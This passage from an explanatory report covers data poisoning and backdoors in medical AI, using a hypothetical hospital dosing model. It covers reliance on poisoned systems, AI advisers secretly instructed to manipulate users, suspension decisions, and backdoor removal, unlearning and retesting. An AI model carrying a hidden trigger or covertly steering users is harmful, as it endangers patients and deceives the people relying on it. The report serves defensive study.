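Poisoning of risk-critical systems may be rare, since many attackers have easier options. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* suggests that for medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, malicious instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. A criminal who wants money from a hospital can lock its computers and demand a ransom, which brings a result within days. Poisoning a dosing model takes longer, and the attacker may never find out whether it worked.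 Poisoning would appeal more to someone who wants the harm to look like an accident, and such attacks are the least likely to be recorded.

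## How people rely on a poisoned system before and after discovery

A dangerous recommendation harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Suppose a pharmacist at the hospital reviews each dose the model recommends before a nurse gives it. She could in principle stop every overdose, but her chances depend on how closely she checks, and a model that is nearly always right gives her little reason to check closely.

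### Why a good record weakens the check

Only one patient in 500 takes the heart drug, so a pharmacist who reviews fifty doses a day sees an overdose caused by the backdoor about once every ten working days. If working out each dose from the chart takes her five minutes, she would spend about 42 hours checking doses for each overdose she found. She has no reason to think there are any to find, and she knows the model agrees with specialists 97% of the time, so skimming its doses seems like a sensible way to get through a shift.

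The pharmacist's own experience also misleads her. An overdose may cause bleeding days later, on another ward. If nobody tells her, she remembers that dose as one more that went well, so even the overdoses she lets through can increase her trust in the system.

A clinician would probably question a dose ten times the usual one, even if the model recommended it. She might accept a dose twice the usual one, since patients' needs differ widely and something in the chart may justify it. She would be much more likely to catch the error if she worked out the dose herself before looking at the model's figure, but then the model would save her no time.

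Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review suggests that language models could make it worse, because fluent text can convey more confidence than the answer deserves, but says the studies it found did not test this directly.

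### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The clearest medical measurement of reliance on AI comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good record. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

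Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The rate fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even for very experienced ones.

The fall probably overstates the damage compared with having no AI, because the radiologists always saw a suggestion and the correct ones may have raised their scores. They also all began with the same run of ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much that run added to their trust. And a system that is wrong 12 times out of 40 gives an alert reader far more chances to become suspicious than the hospital's pharmacist gets from a backdoor that produces an overdose once in 500 patients.

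A later experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI, but in only 23.3% with it. Among moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%.

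Experience seems to have protected people better here than in mammography, though each figure comes from only 30 readings. This may be because a mark on a scan shows the reader exactly where to look, so an expert can examine that spot and dismiss the mark. A dose is just a number, so a pharmacist has to redo the calculation to dismiss it.

### Developers with a poisoned assistant

Neither experiment involved poisoning. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested how 30 professional software developers, 12 of whom worked mainly in security, used a poisoned system. Ten used an assistant that wrote code from a description in English, ten used one that completed lines they had begun to type, and ten had no assistant. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both assistants so that it suggested insecure code for the study's three tasks: encrypting social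 security numbers, searching a student database and looking up internet addresses.

The table shows the share of developers whose finished code contained each flaw. The figures in brackets are the share who got the flaw by accepting the poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Assistant that writes code | Assistant that completes lines | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
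| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Unsafe database search | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Unsafe system command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Nine in ten developers using the code-writing assistant accepted its poisoned database code, but the same share of developers without an assistant made the same kind of mistake by themselves. On the other flaws, developers with the assistant did worse than those without one by 50 to 69 percentage points.

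That gap can't all be attributed to poisoning, because no group used a clean assistant and ordinary assistants also suggest insecure code. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GitHub Copilot wrote 1,689 programs for situations with a high security risk, and about 40% of them were vulnerable. A fourth group using a clean version of the same model would have separated the effect of the poisoning from that of the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

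The interviews help explain why so few people noticed. Most users of the code-writing assistant skimmed the suggestion, ran it and submitted it if it did what the task required. The insecure code worked, so this check could not reveal the flaw. The pharmacist who asks only whether a dose looks reasonable for an adult can miss a harmful dose in much the same way.

Security experts did no better overall. None of the eight experts with an assistant used a secure encryption key, but two of the twelve other developers did. Most of the experts told the researchers afterwards that they had already known about the dangers but had concentrated on getting the code to work in the time available. The groups are too small to show that expertise is useless, and some of the experts knew little about encryption. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a senior pharmacist will catch what a junior one misses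 if both have sixty orders waiting.

The order in which people worked seems to have mattered more. Developers with the line-completing assistant usually began by finding an example on the web, so they already knew what they wanted to type and often ignored the suggestions. One developer with the code-writing assistant noticed during the second task that she had stopped considering other solutions. She wrote the code for the third task herself, and it was secure.

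The participants came from three companies, and the tasks were unrelated to their real jobs, where a colleague or a scanning program might have examined the code later. The assistants were also primitive by current standards. The experiment shows that a last human check can fail badly, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how often people accept poisoned code today.

### Following advice without trusting it

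An update poisoned the hospital's model after the staff had got used to a clean one. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) reproduced that sequence on a small scale. The researchers asked 15 people without professional security experience to set up a work laptop with advice from a chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks, and then the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

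Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. None reported suspecting a deception, but the researchers classed 17 of the participants' ratings of the bad chatbot as distrust and only 11 as trust. For the good chatbot, they classed 34 ratings as trust and 8 as distrust.

People noticed something was wrong with the advice, but several followed it anyway. One person with no experience of firewalls admitted having little confidence in the firewall instructions but still carried them out. Others made excuses for the chatbot, for instance that it was putting convenience ahead of security. They knew one answer was poor but didn't conclude that anyone had tampered with the source.

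The experiment made this more likely because participants had no internet access and were told to base their decisions on the chatbot's advice. A pharmacist has reference books and colleagues to consult, but on a busy night she may not have time, and doubting a dose without checking it doesn't help the patient.

Lit and colleagues also noticed that trust fell when the chatbot described the wrong place on the screen to find a setting, and rose when its directions worked, even among people who didn't understand the advice itself. The directions were easy to check, unlike the advice. A poisoned model can keep giving perfect directions, so this kind of checking increases people's trust in it.

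A larger experiment shows how easily people can miss a hidden aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral AI adviser or to one of two advisers secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful choice. In emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with a friend, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative adviser and 12.8% with the neutral one. When choosing purchases, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative advisers and 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures).

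Between 76% and 87% of people still described the manipulative advisers as helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral one. Up to 29% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the purchases without being asked, but fewer than 10% did in the emotional dilemmas. The choices were hypothetical, and the advisers argued their case over at least ten turns, which a dosing model doesn't do. Their aim also came from instructions rather than poisoned data, but this makes no difference to the user, who can't see the aim in either case.

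The hospital therefore needs to know both the attack success rate, which is how often the dosing model's backdoor produces an overdose, and how often a pharmacist lets that overdose through. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine experiments with 10,101 participants, makes a similar distinction between how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how far people change their beliefs or behaviour.

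### Catching an error without finding the cause

Even a weak reviewer will catch some overdoses. If the pharmacists stop one in five, the chance that they miss all of the first ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so they will probably stop one within weeks.

A pharmacist who stops one of the poisoned model's overdoses has no reason to suspect poisoning. She corrects the dose and moves on, as she does with the model's ordinary mistakes. If the hospital uses the model for 100,000 doses a year, the model will recommend about 200 overdoses for patients on heart drugs and make about 2,800 other errors. If pharmacists catch one in five of each, they stop about 40 of the overdoses and 560 of the other errors.

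As with the original test results, sorting those 600 corrections by drug would expose the backdoor, because the heart drug accounts for one patient in 500 but one correction in 15. If each correction stays in a separate chart, the pharmacists could correct errors from the same backdoor 40 times a year without discovering it. Until they discover the poisoning, the corrections show them only that the model is fallible, which they already knew, and not that someone wanted it to fail.

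### How far trust falls and how much returns

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it forecast better than a human. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet on an AI system's answers and found that a few confidently wrong answers damaged trust, which then recovered very slowly.

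This looks like the opposite of automation bias, and *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, warns about both. The two are compatible because people can turn against a machine only for mistakes they know about. Poisoning hides the mistakes for months, and its discovery reveals them all at once, so the hospital could go from too much trust to too little within a day.

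Most of the research on how trust returns involves robots. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment that measured people's trust before a task, after a success, after a deliberate failure, after an apology and after a short reflection period. After the apology, people's opinion of the robot's communication recovered strongly, but their opinion of its competence recovered only partly and their trust in its independent decisions only modestly. Trust rose and fell the most among the youngest adults, aged 18 to 24, who soon lost the trust that the apology had restored.

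Trust seems harder to repair after repeated failures. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews an earlier experiment in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to restore trust to its original level. But the robot kept making mistakes, so people had little time to forgive one before the next. In another experiment, an explanation restored trust best when it attributed the failure to something outside the robot and worst when it attributed it to a lack of integrity.

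Poisoning is hard to match to any one of these explanations. The supplier can truthfully blame an outside attacker, which should help it regain trust. But the model also secretly acted for someone else in a way its users would never have agreed to, which is close to what people mean by a lack of integrity. Pharmacists may therefore disagree about whether the supplier was a victim or was careless and shares the blame.

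The hospital may also find trust harder to repair because it discovers the poisoning late. *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated emergency in which more people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair their trust during an earlier failure rather than afterwards. The hospital can't explain a poisoned dose during the failure because it doesn't yet know about it.

*From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (Wang et al., 2026), a review of psychological theories about people and computers, goes further, claiming that a single major failure can permanently destroy trust. It also reports that apologies and explanations may be enough after a minor failure, but that a serious one calls for compensation and commitments with clear dates. This distinction is plausible for a hospital whose patients have bled. Showing that the loss of trust is permanent would require evidence over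 years, and the robot experiments measured trust over much shorter periods.

### What a warning does

In the closest experiment to a discovery of poisoning, researchers told some people about deliberate manipulation while it was going on. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask an AI agent for advice. The researchers had instructed the agent to steer each person towards a harmful belief without revealing this aim. After the agent's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they could see which replies used manipulative tactics and what aim those tactics might serve.

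People who saw the warnings shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the agent's aim than people who saw none. They also rated the agent as less reliable, less ethical and less well-intentioned, and its advice as more biased. Trust in a manipulative system can thus fall within one conversation. Some trust remained, since their beliefs still moved towards the agent's aim, though part of that movement may have happened before the warning appeared.

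These warnings were better than any the hospital could expect, because the software took them from the agent's own plan for each reply, which included the tactic the agent had chosen. When the researchers had a language model look for tactics in the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with theirs. The two researchers who labelled the same replies by hand agreed only moderately.

Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative agent. No third group saw the same warnings about an honest agent, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the evidence in the warnings and how much from the mere presence of a warning.

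None of these experiments measured how much people relied on a model after they were told it had been poisoned. Lit and colleagues told participants about the switch to the harmful chatbot, but only after the last question about trust. Based on the other evidence, the hospital can expect trust to fall quickly and return slowly, but how far it would fall after a poisoning, and for how long, is still a guess.

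### Whether distrust spreads

The staff's reaction to the dosing model is weak evidence of what they will do when the untouched sepsis model raises an alarm. Researchers can measure this more directly by asking people about other systems before and after the discovery. Smith and colleagues used a version of this method in their experiment. Before the conversation, and again after learning of the agent's hidden aim, participants rated whether AI assistants in general are competent, honest and on the user's side, and whether they themselves would act on an assistant's advice without double-checking.

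Answers to such questions can reveal a change of opinion about AI assistants in general, but not whether a nurse will ignore a sepsis alarm, which has a different purpose and its own track record. People may also act against their opinions, as the participants who followed advice they distrusted did. To measure the effect on behaviour, a hospital would have to compare how often staff responded to the alarm before and after the news about the dosing model.

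Some people judge AI systems as a group. One participant in the experiment by Lit and colleagues distrusted the good chatbot's sound advice on firewalls because they distrusted AI chatbots in general. Learning that a dosing model had been poisoned would probably make such a person distrust the hospital's other models too. Someone who thinks of the sepsis alarm as medical equipment might not connect it with the dosing model.

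Distrust may also move from the system to the people who run it. Hershkovitz argues that when a government's digital services become unreliable, citizens blame the institution rather than the algorithm, and that attackers can use this to weaken public confidence. He doesn't measure whom people blame. The same could happen to the hospital, since patients don't choose its suppliers and may not know their names.

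### Suspicion without proof

Hershkovitz also writes that even the suspicion of poisoning degrades confidence, and that leaders then slow their decisions, overrule automated systems or abandon AI tools altogether, which gives the adversary an advantage. If he is right, an attacker could gain that advantage by raising suspicion, without poisoning anything.

Some experiments support the first step of this argument. A warning lowered people's opinion of the manipulative agent, and visible errors lowered trust in robots. But in those cases the manipulation and errors were real, and participants had something to observe. Suspicion based only on a rumour or a news report about another hospital may have less effect.

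The evidence for the second step is mixed. People who distrusted the chatbot's security advice often followed it because they had nothing else to go on. A commander with one source of information and ten minutes to decide may do the same. Abandoning a tool is easier when there is a familiar alternative, such as the dosing tables the pharmacists used before. The experiments tested members of the public, developers and radiologists, none of whom had to decide for a whole organisation. Hershkovitz gives no data on what leaders do, and later in the memorandum he lists how organisations respond to suspected poisoning as one of the subjects that still need research.

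The last step depends on how good the tool was, because leaders lose something when they stop using an accurate system but may decide better without a poor one. Slowing down can also be the right response if it gives someone time to check. The claim is best read as a plausible warning about some organisations, not a finding about how leaders behave.

### False claims of poisoning

Suppose someone anonymously tells the hospital that its dosing model is poisoned but gives no details. Tests and scans can't rule out a rare trigger, so nobody can fully disprove the claim. A false claim, which takes a minute to make, could therefore cause the same doubts as a true one, at least until the staff decide how seriously to take it.

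How much weight a poisoning warning deserves depends on who sends such warnings. Imagine 10,000 hospitals, each with one model, of which 100 are poisoned. If 10 hospitals with poisoned models receive a warning, along with 99 of the 9,900 with clean models, about 9% of the warnings are true. That would justify an investigation. If hoaxers instead write to 990 hospitals with clean models, only 1% of the warnings are true. This is the same as the share of poisoned models, so receiving a warning doesn't change the probability that a hospital's model is poisoned.

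Hoaxes may at first lead hospitals to switch off good models. Once hospitals have learned to ignore anonymous messages, they may also ignore a genuine warning from an employee of the supplier. Hershkovitz describes a related danger in public health, where someone could poison a surveillance system so that it raises false alarms about outbreaks. Officials who had responded to several false alarms might be slow to act on a real one.

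The hospital can partly protect itself by asking for details. If the message names the heart drug, the pharmacists can pull the charts of a few hundred patients who take it and compare the model's doses with the specialists'. If the claim is true, the difference would show up at once. Ruling out a false claim would take an afternoon, although the sender could then name another drug. A claim that names no drug, supplier, dataset or date gives the hospital nothing to check, so the hospital can reasonably give it less weight. This rule would disadvantage an honest informant who knows only part of the story, so the hospital should at least write back and ask for more.

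### Correction and over-correction

Not every fall in trust is damage. The pharmacists relied on the dosing model too much before the discovery, so their trust becomes more justified as it falls. Smith and colleagues similarly treat their participants' lower ratings of the manipulative agent as a sign that the warnings worked.

To tell whether staff have corrected their reliance on the model or over-corrected, the hospital can record how often they accept its right doses and how often they accept its wrong ones. This requires specialists to work out the correct dose for a sample of patients without seeing the model's answer. The figures below are invented and assume the model gets 9,700 of 10,000 doses right.

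| Staff behaviour | Right doses accepted | Wrong doses accepted | Right doses rejected | Wrong doses let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discovery | 98% | 70% | 194 | 210 |
| Caution where the model is weak | 97% | 30% | 291 | 90 |
| Caution about everything | 70% | 20% | 2,910 | 60 |

Staff correct their reliance on the model if they become more cautious only where it is weak. They then let through 120 fewer wrong doses and reject only about 100 more right ones. If they become cautious about everything, they stop another 30 wrong doses but reject another 2,619 right ones, or 87 for each extra error they catch. This wider caution could still be worthwhile if all 30 errors were potentially fatal and nobody knew which patients were at risk. Once the hospital knows that the backdoor concerns the heart drug, staff can ignore the model for patients on that drug and use it for the rest.

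What counts as over-correction therefore changes with time. At discovery, broad distrust is reasonable because the hospital doesn't yet know what else is affected. Three months later, it may have traced the false records, found that the sepsis model's supplier never used them, and tested both models on the patients most likely to be affected. If staff still reject as many of the sepsis model's alarms as in the first week, their distrust is no longer based on the evidence.

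Trust can also return before the system is fixed. The robot experiments count an apology as successful if people trust the robot more afterwards, whether or not the robot has improved. A supplier that apologises well and blames an outside attacker might regain the pharmacists' trust while the backdoor is still in the model. The pharmacists would then again accept a larger share of the model's right doses, but also of its wrong ones.

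## What suspicion, repair and fallback cost

Even if an apology wins back the pharmacists' trust, the hospital's model may still be poisoned, and the hospital has to decide whether to keep using it before finding out. Keeping it running until there is proof could expose more patients to overdoses, but switching off a sound model would also harm patients, because staff would make mistakes that the model prevents.

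### When to suspend the model

Suppose a clean dosing model prevents 400 errors a year compared with pharmacists working alone. A poisoned version still prevents nearly all of those errors but also causes 200 overdoses a year, and the hospital considers each overdose as bad as twelve ordinary errors. The overdoses then do as much harm as 2,400 ordinary errors, so using the poisoned model instead of pharmacists alone does net harm equal to about 2,000 errors a year.

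If q is the probability that the model is poisoned, keeping it on prevents 400 × (1 − q) errors on average and adds harm equal to 2,000 × q. These are equal when q is 400/(400 + 2,000), or about 17%. Above that, suspension is better. In the earlier scanning example, a flagged model had about a 15% chance of being poisoned, so it would be slightly better for the hospital to keep the model running while investigating. A second, independent flag raised the chance to 77%, which would clearly justify suspension.

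The threshold depends on how serious the overdoses are and on how well the pharmacists manage alone.

| Illustrative case | Errors a clean model prevents | Net harm from a poisoned model | Suspend above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 400 | 2,000 | 17% |
| Overdoses five times as serious | 400 | 11,600 | 3% |
| Overdoses a third as serious | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| Pharmacists make 300 fewer errors alone | 100 | 2,300 | 4% |
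| Pharmacists make 400 more errors alone | 800 | 1,600 | 33% |

If the pharmacists alone did as well as the clean model, the threshold would be zero, and the hospital could switch the model off at the slightest suspicion.

If a warning names the heart drug, the hospital can suspend the model only for patients on that drug. They are one patient in 500, so the hospital would give up less than one prevented error a year. If the model is poisoned, the suspension would avoid harm equal to 2,400 errors. Suspending it is therefore worthwhile when the chance of poisoning is above about 0.03%.

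Yearly averages don't show when an attack will do its harm. If the attacker can put the trigger phrase into referral letters, a year's overdoses could happen in one day, which is a reason to suspend the system sooner. Suspending it also carries risk, because staff have to go back to the old dosing tables and may make mistakes on the first few shifts. Those early mistakes are a stronger argument against a short suspension than a long one. The probability used in the formula is often a guess, and if experts' estimates run from 5% to 40%, the formula can't settle whether to suspend. Spending an afternoon checking the patients most at risk would then be more useful than debating the estimate further.

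### A second model as a backup

The hospital could keep another supplier's model in reserve, or run both and act only on doses they agree on. If each model fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if 10% of each model's failures have a common cause, that cause alone makes them fail together in 0.1 × 0.001 of cases, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the independent rate.

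A third model with the same weakness would barely help, because that weakness would still make all three fail together once in 10,000 demands. Cutting the share of failures the models have in common from 10% to 5% would halve how often they fail together. The hospital may therefore gain more from one backup with a different origin than from several similar ones.

If both models had inherited the heart-drug backdoor from the same dataset or base model, they would agree on an overdose even more often, once in every 500 patients, which is 20 times the rate of once in 10,000. The hospital can ask each supplier what data and base model it used, though a supplier may not know everything that went into a base model that someone else trained. An old dosing formula might be less accurate than a second advanced model but still be the better backup, because web pages and published weights can't corrupt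 it.

### Falling back on people

If the pharmacists work out all 100,000 doses a year by hand at five minutes each, they need about 8,300 hours, roughly what five people work in a year. A hospital that cut those posts after buying the model can't suspend it quickly, even if the threshold for suspending it is met.

The remaining staff may also be out of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-spotting AI tool in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared these with examinations from the three months before the tool arrived.

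Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients examined without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation and trends over time as other possible causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so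 the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, though advanced ones were too rare for a firm conclusion.

Other critics question what the fall means. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the fall as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. A hospital that has just suspended its model needs those skills. Replying to the letters, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers.

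A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

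The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore be temporary. If so, it matters most in the first weeks of a suspension, and the Norwegian averages could hide an early drop because they cover a longer period. The result for the experienced doctors is also compatible with a moderate loss, since their odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24% or risen by as much as 12%.

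Neither study shows how well the hospital's pharmacists would dose patients without the model. Calculating a dose is a different skill from searching a moving image, and a pharmacist can look up the method. But the doctors in both studies had worked without AI before they got it, while a pharmacist who has only checked the model's doses has no earlier skill to fall back on.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of how people perform with and without it. If the pharmacists practice on real patients by working without the model on one shift in 20, the hospital will miss about 20 of the 400 errors it would have prevented each year. Suppose this practice prevents errors at a rate of 400 a year while the model is suspended. It then prevents more errors than it lets through only if the model is suspended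 for more than 5% of the year, or about 18 days. Practice on old charts puts no patients at risk, so it makes more sense for a model that the hospital rarely suspends.

### Tracing past decisions

Suspending the model protects future patients, but the hospital also has to find patients who have already received a dangerous dose. If the poisoning went unnoticed for the 6 to 12 months that Abtahi and colleagues estimate, the model made 50,000 to 100,000 recommendations in that time. Once the pharmacists know the heart drug is involved, they need to review only 100 to 200 of those recommendations.

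If they don't know the trigger, they can run the old charts through the model the hospital used before the suspicious update and review only the doses that differ. If ordinary retraining changed the dose for 1% of patients, comparing a full year of charts would produce about 1,000 harmless differences along with the 200 overdoses. Reviewing all 1,200 would take about 100 hours, compared with 8,300 hours for every dose. The comparison would miss any backdoor already in the older version.

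The comparison requires records that many hospitals might not think to keep. For each recommendation, the pharmacists need the chart as it was at the time, the model version, the recommended dose and the dose the patient received. If the hospital kept only the final dose, nobody can tell whether the model or a pharmacist chose it. If the model searched a store of guidelines, the pharmacists also need the guidelines as they stood that day.

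Tracing also helps prevent a second round of poisoning. Every overdose that a pharmacist accepted is now in a patient's record as the dose given. If the supplier trains the next model on those records, the new model will learn to repeat the old one's mistakes even if the attacker does nothing more.

### Going back or starting again

The easiest repair is to return to an earlier version, but the hospital needs a stored copy and good reason to believe it predates the tampering. If someone altered the supplier's records in March, February's version is probably free of that backdoor, though it lacks any improvements made since. If the backdoor was in the published weights that the supplier started from, every version has it.

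Retraining from scratch without the poisoned data removes its influence completely, but the supplier has to find all of that data first. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that an investigation may identify only some of it, and the rest can then put the same trigger into the new model. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant their gibberish backdoor, so if an attacker had inserted 500, a supplier that deleted half of them might still leave enough for the backdoor to work.

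The amount of retraining needed depends on how far back the supplier has to go. Repeating the final training on patient records is a much smaller job than retraining a general-purpose language model, for which the supplier may lack both the data and the computers. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, call full retraining "often impractical" at modern scale. Like the other repair studies here, theirs measures computing but doesn't give a price that a hospital could budget for.

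### Cutting the backdoor out

Pruning switches off the parts of a model that seem to carry the backdoor. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues compared simple pruning with two newer methods on image classifiers. One rejects inputs that produce suspicious activations, and the other corrects the activations so that the model can still answer.

| Method | Triggered images on which the attack still worked | Accuracy of poisoned models on ordinary images | Accuracy of clean models after the same treatment |
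|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The figures for clean models matter because most flagged models may be clean, and a hospital that pruned every flagged model would then mostly damage sound ones. Correcting activations did far less damage, but its developers first trained the method on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them deliberately poisoned, and no hospital has a comparable collection of dosing models.

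SEAM, another TrojAI method, works without knowledge of the trigger. It trains the model on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its main task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the main task with a small set of clean examples. Reese and colleagues call it promising but note that suitable clean data can be expensive in medicine. They conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is still unsolved.

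*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports better results for a more recent method, which cut attack success by more than 95% on six open language models. It altered only 0.1% of their neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tests. The developers ran these tests themselves, and backdoor scanners have done worse when other teams tested them. The method looks for triggers by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. That suits a chatbot that should refuse some requests, but a request for a dose looks the same whether the answer will be safe or not.

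### Making a model forget

Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without full retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight unlearning methods the exact list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. Even under these generous conditions, no method consistently matched full retraining on either a small image classifier or a language model with 355 million parameters.

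The results depended on the kind of poison. In one experiment, the researchers poisoned 2.5% of the images to lower the classifier's overall accuracy, which fell to 69.6%. Further training on only the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But this training usually failed to remove targeted poison, even when ordinary accuracy stayed high. A supplier could therefore restore a model's test accuracy and still leave dangerous targeted poison in place.

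Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the model's weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a small amount of computation isn't enough to move them back. The poisoned examples also seem to move the weights in a direction that clean examples barely affect, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the change. *MUBox* (2025), a separate comparison that also assumes the owner has found the poisoned data, likewise reports that success varies widely with the type and setting of the attack.

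An attacker can make a model slower to repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who slow down some unlearning methods by contributing carefully chosen data and later asking for its deletion. This attack can harm the model's owner without making the model less accurate.

Trying unlearning first can still make sense. If an attempt costs 10% as much as retraining, it saves money on average as long as it works more than 10% of the time. But the supplier has to be able to tell whether it worked. A supplier that mistakes a failure for a success will skip retraining, and the overdoses will continue.

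### Training with a guarantee

Some training methods mathematically guarantee that limited tampering can't change a model's answer. Reese and colleagues mention one that adds random noise during training. They see such methods as a way out of the cycle in which attackers adapt to each new defence, but they give no figures for the accuracy lost or the extra computing required.

In an invented example of a design based on voting, a supplier splits its patient records into 50 groups, trains a separate model on each group, and has the models vote on whether a patient needs a low, normal or high dose. Each altered record can affect only one model. If 40 models vote for a normal dose and 10 for a high one, an attacker has to change at least 15 votes to produce a tie, so the answer is safe against up to 14 altered records, even if nobody knows what the trigger is.

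Training takes about as much computation as before, because each of the 50 models trains on only a fiftieth of the data, but the hospital has to run all 50 for every dose. The loss of accuracy could be worse. If 100 of the supplier's 50,000 records come from patients on the heart drug, each model trains on about two of them, which is hardly enough to learn how the drug changes the dose. The guarantee may reduce accuracy most for the rare patients whom a backdoor can most easily target.

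The guarantee also covers only the records the supplier divided. If all 50 models start from the same poisoned base model, one backdoor can change every vote.

### Bringing the model back

Before it restores the service, the hospital has to test the repaired model as if it were new. It can test for the known backdoor by checking the model's doses for 300 heart-drug patients. If all 300 are right, the hospital can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the remaining failure rate for that group is no higher than 1%. Checking those doses would take the pharmacists about 25 hours but wouldn't show whether the attacker planted a second trigger.

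A scan may be less useful after a repair that only weakens the backdoor. In a TrojAI test on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less reliably than usual, the four best detectors had widely varying results, the worst of them close to guessing. All four had scored perfectly on the original test models. In an earlier round with smaller models, weak backdoors made little difference. All of these backdoors were weak from the start, so these results only suggest what might happen after a repair.

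A model can also pass the checks designed for unlearning and still be poisoned. The standard check is whether the model still shows signs of having seen the deleted data. Most of the unlearning methods Pawelczyk and colleagues tested did well on it, but a more sensitive check found traces of the poison.

Even an imperfect repair could leave the hospital better off with the model than without it. In the illustrative figures, a repair that stopped 95% of the overdoses would leave harm equal to 120 errors a year, while the model would still prevent 400. The net benefit would be 280 errors in 100,000 doses, so a fall in accuracy of 0.28 percentage points would cancel it. Schoepf and Foster's improved unlearning method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. If the dosing model lost either amount, the hospital would do better without it.

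The pharmacists' original test of 10,000 patients might not reveal a fall of 0.28 points, because chance can move its score by about 0.3 points either way. Running the old and repaired versions on the same charts would give a more precise comparison. The calculation assumes that the trigger stays as rare as before, which is reasonable for a heart drug but not for a phrase that an attacker can write into charts.

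## Which evidence can restore justified trust

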